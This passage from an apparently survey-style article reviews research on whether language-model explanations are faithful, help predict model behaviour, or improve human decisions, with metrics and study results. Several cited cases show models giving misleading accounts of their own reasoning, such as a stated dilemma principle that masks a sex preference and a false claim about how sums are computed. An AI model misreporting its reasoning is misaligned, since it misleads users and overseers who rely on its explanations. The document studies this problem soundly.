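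If the reasoning is wrong, being faithful to it can lower accuracy. *RFEval* (2026) gave reasoning models an argument for an incorrect answer and tested whether their answers followed from their stated reasoning. A model that accepts the argument and answers accordingly is faithful but wrong. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, not significantly different from zero.

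### Correct answers inside the explanations

An explanation written by someone who knows the correct answer can carry that knowledge into the experiment. The worked examples of Dhaini and colleagues already contain their own correct answers, and they do not reveal the answers to the test questions. Even so, the model's self-explanations were more useful when it knew the correct answer. The researchers compared explanations of the model's original wrong answers with explanations the model had rewritten from the correct label. When examples were chosen at random, the rewritten explanations raised average accuracy by 0.047 on the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, an effect several times larger than that of selecting for faithfulness. They raised accuracy by 0.177 on the logic problems but lowered it by 0.035 on common sense.

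An explanation can leak the answer more directly when it accompanies the test question itself. In Carton and colleagues' E-SNLI data, annotators marked nearly 40% of the words in entailment examples but only 16% in neutral ones. A model trained on rationales can learn to predict the class partly from the number of words marked, which may explain some of its improvement on E-SNLI. WikiAttack had a similar clue, since rationales covered 35% of the words in personal attacks but very few in other comments. Rationales did not raise accuracy there, but the researchers had few comments with rationales.

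Wang and Wei's controls against copying do not exclude every leak of this kind. Deleting "The answer is 7" from a solution may still leave the 7 in the last calculation, and shuffling will not remove it. The second model would then be recovering a result that the first model had worked out, which is a real use of the reasoning but differs from being reminded of relevant facts. Wang and Wei tested deleting answer statements on multiple-choice questions, where the correct option is often a phrase or a judgement, whereas on mathematics problems an intermediate result can be nearly the whole answer.

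### When explanations lower accuracy

Training on explanations can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, once with only the correct answers and once with a written explanation before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. With explanations, accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics tasks but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, including sentiment classification, topic classification and paraphrase recognition.

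To find out why training on explanations had lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless tokens of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm must have come from the content of the explanations rather than their format or the additional computation.

The model's reasoning was illogical in 57 of 100 examined cases where it answered wrongly after training with explanations but correctly after training without them. In another 18, the reasoning was sensible but missed the point. For example, the model observed that a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference concerned a company's decisions, and classified it as business when the correct class was science and technology. In 23 others, the reasoning merely repeated the question. Only two answers contradicted the reasoning before them, so in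 most of these errors the answer agreed with bad reasoning.

Gains tended to be larger on harder tasks, where the model was less accurate after training on answers alone. On an easy classification task, a model can often answer correctly without an explanation, and writing one first gives it a chance to make a mistake. Zhu and colleagues also found losses with several other models and with explanations by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. However, all the models they trained were small and are now old, so the share of tasks with losses may well differ for current models.

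They also measured how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, defining confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Training with explanations improved this match on 12 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell on 11, so on at least five tasks the match improved even though the model became less accurate.

Explanations in a prompt can also lower accuracy. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini's explanations lowered average accuracy on entailment from 0.724 to 0.608, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 0.735 to 0.435. For this benchmark, the researchers had told o3-mini to connect the two sentences without hinting at the label. Such an explanation can be true and relevant but still leave out why the answer is "neutral" and not "entailment", a distinction the examples need to make clear. Explanations written by people had almost no effect on average accuracy, which was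 0.726.

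## Whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour

A gain in accuracy shows that an explanation helps its reader find the correct answer. When o3-mini's explanations made other models better at recognising sarcasm, readers learned about sarcasm but not about how those models work. A person who relies on a model often needs to know what it will output next time, including when it will be wrong. Simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict the model's outputs when given the explanation. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

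Researchers use two versions of the test. In the first, the observer predicts the output on the same input that the explanation covers. In the second, the observer reads an input, the model's answer and the explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. The second version is more demanding, as the Spielberg classifier shows. Both explanations of the first review, the director's name and the wonderful ending, lead the observer to the right prediction in the first version. When the review is changed to call the ending dreadful, only the director's name does.

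### Predicting the output that was explained

The same-input version is vulnerable to label leakage, because most explanations give away the answer they explain. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer for about 85% of a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of e-SNLI examples. They wanted a score that would also credit the rest of the explanation, though they don't consider leakage a fault in itself.

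Their observer is a T5 model trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. During training they sometimes hide the input and sometimes the explanation, so that the observer learns to work with either one alone. For each example it then predicts the output $\hat{y}_i$ from the input $x_i$ and explanation $e_i$ together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, the example goes into the leaking group ($k=1$), and otherwise into the non-leaking group ($k=0$). With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

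$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Among those 90, the observer is right 60 times from the input alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 0.33. Among the other 10, it is right 6 times from the input alone and 5 times with the explanation, a loss of 0.10. The unadjusted gain over all 100 examples is 0.29, but the leakage-adjusted score is 0.12 because it weights both groups equally.

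The adjustment changed the ranking of explanations on the common-sense questions. The scores below are in percentage points, and the row for people concerns predicting the labels that people gave:

| Source of the explanations | Observer's accuracy | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that answers and then explains its answer | 92.3% | -1.3 |
| A model that explains without seeing its answer | 81.1% | -7.1 |
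| A model that explains every option before a second model chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |

The observer was most accurate when given explanations written after the answer. But these explanations have an adjusted score close to zero, so they did little beyond revealing the answer.

However, equal weighting means that when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. These are also an unusual sample, because they are by definition the explanations from which the observer guessed wrongly, and some of them will have pointed to the wrong answer. Misleading explanations in this group lowered the score of the model that explained without seeing its answer.

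Three of the researchers also took the observer's role on 600 examples. Their results had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's on whether an explanation leaked the answer, but only 0.29 on whether it helped. Crowd workers who rated the quality of explanations did not favour the ones with high adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation leaked the answer.

Sun avoids the problem by scoring only highlighted words. A second network with the same architecture learns to predict the original model's outputs, with and without the highlights, and the score is the difference in accuracy. But highlights can also leak the label, as the number of marked words did in E-SNLI.

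### Predicting the output on a changed input

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the changed-input version for free-form written explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If the model then answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation is misleading, even though that answer is correct.

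In one real case, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation was factually sound and logically coherent, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

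To turn such cases into a score, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common sense to fill gaps. This removed a good many questions, because in one of the two tasks, StrategyQA, fewer than 60% had an implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions $C^*$ on which the implied answer $h_e(x')$ matches the model's actual answer $o_{x'}$:

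$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

A very narrow explanation could have high precision on questions that are nearly copies of the original. A second score, generality, therefore measures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are, as 1 minus the average similarity between them. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated.

On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after answering made little difference. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test detects bad explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. They conclude that training models to write explanations people like may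 not make the models easier to predict.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would predict the model's answers without an explanation. On yes-or-no questions, they would be right about half the time by guessing, and more often by assuming that the model answers correctly.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure that baseline and subtract it. A predictor model sees the original question, the answer of the model under study and a changed question. It predicts the answer to the changed question once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

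$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.30. This means the explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. The measure becomes unreliable when the baseline is very high, because a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 would score 0.50 for only one more correct prediction in a hundred.

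Mayne and colleagues took their changed questions from real tables of data instead of inserting words or asking a language model for variations. One row might describe a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and a certain type of chest pain, and the model has to predict whether he has heart disease. The changed question is another row from the same table, differing in at most two features. These changes are realistic and can combine, unlike single-word insertions. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

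They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictor models. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%). Gains increased with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones.

A perfect score was impossible because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated the highest possible score for two models by sampling many answers and considering a predictor that would always name the most common one. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6% against a limit of 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B's scored 34.9% against a limit of 91.0%, so both provided less than half of the possible improvement.

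Some explanations are also badly misleading, which the averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Among the ten models whose rates they list, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one example, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle it should have continued again, whereas a preference for sparing women would explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

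The broader results don't support the idea that models mainly hide their social biases. In the income task, changes to education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex, race and age had no clear effect.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A predictor might benefit from any sensible discussion of the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

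| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

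The advantage is real but small, since borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore information about the task or about how models in general tend to judge it. The remainder need not come from a model observing its own decision, because a second copy of the same model that had never processed the original question would tend to judge it the same way and might explain the answer just as well.

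### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result for explanations of behaviour on realistic prompts in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour in the replies. An automated investigator then edited each such prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

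In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30 replies. The original names had misled the model, because the code did not use the parameters as a maximum and a minimum.

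Each investigation provides test questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. A predictor reads the conversation, with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour, and judges whether the edit would change the behaviour.

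Without special training, the explanations of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the explanations that the investigations had produced. The new explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. A strong predictor could already judge most edits well from the conversation, so relying on a wrong explanation was more likely to make its predictions worse.

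Training the models to answer the yes-or-no questions directly worked much better. Both models learned to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. So the models could learn to predict their own behaviour without learning to write explanations that helped others predict it.

This ability did not appear to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models, both learned to predict that model's behaviour equally well. This conflicts with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found, but the tests differ substantially. Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models without further training, while this test compared predictions after training on about 24,000 examples.

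### Does the task explain the difference?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest, with good reason, that the contrast with the positive results may come from the kind of task. A patient record has around ten features, and the changed record differs in at most two. An explanation that names the three or four most important features, and the direction of each one's effect, therefore covers a large share of the possible changes. In an open conversation, the decisive feature could be a parameter name or the position of an item in a list, and the model may never mention it. The screening also selected surprising behaviour, which probably favours cases where the obvious explanation is wrong.

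In one such case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. After the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

Predictor strength is a less likely cause. An explanation can add less when the predictor is strong, and Mayne and colleagues did not use the most capable models as predictors. But in the other study, untrained explanations did not help the weaker predictors either.

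Explanations do not always improve predictions much, even on tabular data. Among the seven datasets, the average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, which also consist of a few clearly defined features. The gain may depend on whether the model can and does state its criteria, rather than on how neatly the input is laid out. Running the same models and predictors on tabular and non-tabular inputs would help to settle this. Until then, a gain measured on patient records is weak evidence that a chatbot's explanation of an odd reply helps predict its behaviour.

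### People and models as predictors

All of these gains come from models predicting other models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared model judges with people, using StrategyQA and follow-up questions created in seven ways. Three language models wrote some questions freely, and the others came from controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key term for a related one, or adding a relevant fact.

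In the human study, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Over 700 questions, the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Part of the added confidence may come from considering each question a second time, but it is still worrying that the explanations made people much more confident and hardly more accurate.

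Judging from the participants' notes, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. In one misleading case, the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

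The gains for model judges were far larger, at about 0.31 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. Some of the gain may be due to the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker judge had an accuracy of 0.405 on one type of follow-up, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The judges could decline to predict, and if refusals counted as failures, an explanation could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to answer.

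Judges tended to assume too readily that the model would repeat its original answer. Reading an explanation made them less likely to do so, especially when that answer had been wrong.

Model judges were also a poor substitute for people here, matching the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implies, rather than predicting what a model will do.

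### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning compared

Simulatability depends only on the observer's predictions, so it can be used to compare very different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses it to compare importance scores with explanations that models write themselves. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that could not be answered from the passage. The researchers formed 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict that model's answer to the other.

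To put importance scores into words, they inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence in more fluent language. The table shows how many percentage points each format added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Format | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
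|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The top word did not help without its context, and rewriting the evidence as fluent prose removed most of its value. A quoted sentence was several times as helpful as the explanation the model wrote afterwards, so written explanations do not necessarily communicate better than highlights.

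Reasoning before the answer did best by a wide margin, unlike in either StrategyQA study. The passages may explain the difference. In one example, the reasoning included the remark that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question asked when the Eastern office was founded. The remark helped the predictor correctly expect that the model would give no answer, although the information in it was about the passage rather than the model.

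The researchers confirmed that much of the gain did not depend on which model's reasoning the predictor saw. They gave it one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, for the other two models.

### From useful predictions to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they describe a score of 1 as perfectly faithful. That description assumes the converse, that an explanation that helps with prediction is faithful. Even if every faithful explanation helped with prediction, some explanations that help could still be false.

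Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to add 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method is a good example. An observer who had never learned to add could use that description to predict the model's answers to thousands of other sums. The description would earn a high score while being wrong about the process. (An observer who can already add would gain nothing, so the same explanation would score zero.)

Researchers can respond by testing inputs on which the stated process and its rivals lead to different outputs. If the model sometimes gets long sums wrong, the schoolbook method will not predict its errors, but a better account might. Swapping the men and the women in the traffic dilemma was a test of this kind. Each test rules out some false explanations, but researchers can only test for rivals that they think of or that happen to lead to different outputs in the data.

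The choice of inputs also affects whether a prediction test detects omissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that reasoning can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction and still leave out a planted cue. If the cue is present in every test input, or in none of them, leaving it out does not lower the observer's accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can check, not as a description of the model's internal computation. Such a claim is often enough to predict whether a loan model will treat two applicants differently. It is not enough to show that a model will behave the same way in untested circumstances, because two processes that agree on every test so far could differ there.

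Comparing a model's own explanations with borrowed ones addresses this more directly, because a model's own explanations should help more if they contain information about that model. They did help more, but the difference was a few percentage points in a gain of about a third. The headline gain of 11.0% to 36.5% should therefore not be taken as a measure of how faithful the explanations are.

### When a faithful explanation does not help

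A gain of zero doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful either, because a strong predictor may not need it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models explanations of how a classifier had labelled some example texts and asked them to predict its labels for new ones. The new texts were chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Predictors given only the task description and class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of its errors. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

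This is probably because the predictors were solving the classification task themselves, and models tend to make similar mistakes. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. This is a reason for caution about instructions like those in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses the normalised gain and tells its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour instead of answering the question.

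Researchers had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor had to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested that remedy with an explanation that reveals only which real class each label stands for. It beat every genuine explanation of the same type, so hiding the class names had brought back label leakage. They recommend including such a leaking explanation for comparison, choosing tasks that predictors cannot easily solve unaided, and testing more cases where the model is wrong. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently.

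An explanation can also be faithful but too complex to use. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's complete weights, which determine every output but from which a human reader can learn almost nothing. A low score is fair if the explanation was meant for people, since it did not help them. The score then depends on both the explanation and its reader. A long, accurate list of conditions, for example, might be useless to a small predictor but very helpful to a large one, and averaging over several predictors would hide the difference.

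## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A doctor who reads a model's explanation wants to treat the patient correctly, and seldom wants to predict the model's next output. An explanation's human utility is how much it improves what people do, for example by helping them make more correct decisions or decide faster. People can like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, or feel that they understand the model better, and still make the same decisions.

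People can dislike an explanation that helps them. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a prediction, improved people's performance on the task but scored poorly on satisfaction and simplicity.

### Counting decisions

In the basic experiment, some people decide alone, some see the model's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. The fair test of the explanation is to compare the last two groups, because comparing the people who saw an explanation with those who decided alone would also count the benefit of seeing the answer.

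Researchers also count how often people accept the model's wrong answers, which they call overreliance, and how often people reject its right ones. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Alone | With the answer | With the answer and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | – | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | – | 12 | 19 |
| Agreement with the model | – | 68 | 82 |
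| Correct decisions | 65 | 74 | 74 |

The explanation makes people accept seven more right answers and seven more wrong ones. They agree with the model far more often, but they make no more correct decisions. In general, if $a$ is the model's accuracy, $p$ the share of its right answers that people accept and $q$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept, then for yes-or-no questions

$$\text{accuracy of decisions} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

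If the model were right on 90 of the 100 questions and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to about 85. People would still be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they could make 90 correct decisions by accepting every answer.

### Experiments with older models

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. In earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, they found that people helped by a model were less accurate than the model alone. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0%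 of the time.

They recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They picked examples on which the model was about as accurate as people (84% on reviews and 65% on the LSAT), and paid a bonus for accuracy higher than the model's, so copying the model wouldn't earn it. Everyone who had help from the model saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and short arguments written by experts for the LSAT.

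On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted words supporting its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally helped when the model was right, but on beer reviews and the LSAT they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, although 70% of the people who saw them on beer reviews rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

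In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed each of 480 people 48 comments by Wikipedia editors and asked them to guess whether a small minority, a larger minority, a majority or a large majority of other people would call each comment toxic. They deliberately picked many comments that their model misjudged, so its accuracy was only 37.5% and people could not improve just by agreeing with it more.

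| Help | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

The prediction made people agree with the model more. The highlights did not significantly change agreement or accuracy, but people who saw a prediction decided about two seconds faster when they also had highlights. When people had highlights without a prediction, they wrongly called fewer harmless comments toxic (13.3% instead of 17.9%) but missed more toxic ones (35.3% instead of 27.6%), presumably because they paid less attention to text the model had not highlighted.

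*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the human utility of a written explanation by comparing a person's answers before and after reading it. An explanation is "useful" if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, "not useful" if the person is wrong after reading it, and "unsure" if the person was right both times. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The explanations came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5.

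On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, 18% of explanations were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. On a set of school science questions, the shares were 15%, 55% and 30%. Joshi and colleagues consider this far from satisfactory, but the 18% somewhat understates how useful the explanations were, because an explanation cannot correct an answer that is already right. People answered at most 53% of the StrategyQA questions wrongly at first, and they corrected at least a third of those answers after seeing the explanation. Some of the corrections may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

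Whether the model answered a question correctly was almost unrelated to whether its explanation was useful (an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). The large version of T5 was the most accurate of the three models on StrategyQA but also had the highest share of explanations that were not useful.

### Current language models and wrong answers

These three experiments used older models, and newer ones write far more fluent explanations. People shown explanations still tend to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources, or both. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources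 increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and the questions they belonged to may have differed in other ways.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check the answer. High school graduates saw problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each:

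| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

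Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures fit this conclusion for one-sided arguments but not for reasoning, which increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The advantage of arguments for and against is also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so accepting 46.9% of them instead of 54.2% is a difference of about seven judgments.

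Which format is best also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, those who saw the reasoning would have judged 72% of answers correctly, and those who saw both sides only 66%. (People might become less suspicious of a more accurate model, so this is only a rough guide.)

### When explanations did help

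The clearest benefit comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that 60% of its answers were right:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
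| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They did better than the model alone but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, but a gain of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance.

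The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw a model's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

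The difference is probably due to how easily people could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. A reader checking a description of a visual pattern has to match words to shapes and more or less solve the puzzle. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the answer.

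But ease of checking cannot fully explain when explanations help, because Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations as the expert explanations in their new experiment, where they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Bansal and colleagues had limited the arguments to two sentences and had written a plausible case for wrong options as well as right ones, which may have left readers with little to check.

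To be useful, an explanation also has to contain something people would not have worked out themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's solution, a difference of about four judgments. They could evidently solve most of the problems themselves, so the solutions added little. When language models had to judge the answers without reasoning first, seeing a solution raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

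Written explanations have done better than highlights on toxic posts, perhaps for a similar reason. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed moderators a sentence stating the stereotype that a post implied. On hard toxic posts, explanations by GPT-3.5 improved accuracy by 2.4%, and those by experts improved it by 7.2%. These sentences pointed out a meaning that the reader might have missed, whereas a highlight only marks words already in view.

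Checking also takes effort, and a long explanation can make it harder. People who looked for errors in models' reasoning for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the reasoning was too long, repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web instead. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made outside checks easier by putting two evidence documents one click away. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use a model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research.

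Explanations of the verdict did not significantly change how often people used correct verdicts (76%, against 73% without an explanation) or incorrect ones (39%, against 36%). But people read less when they had an explanation, with 57% opening every document, against 83% without one. The explanations may therefore have saved effort without making decisions noticeably worse, a benefit that counting correct decisions would not measure.

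### Are more faithful explanations more useful?

There is a good argument that faithful explanations should help people make better decisions. If a film-review classifier relies on the word "Spielberg", highlighting that word gives people a reason to reject its answer, while highlighting a sentence about the wonderful ending hides the problem. But this only works when people can recognise that the model's reason is a bad one.

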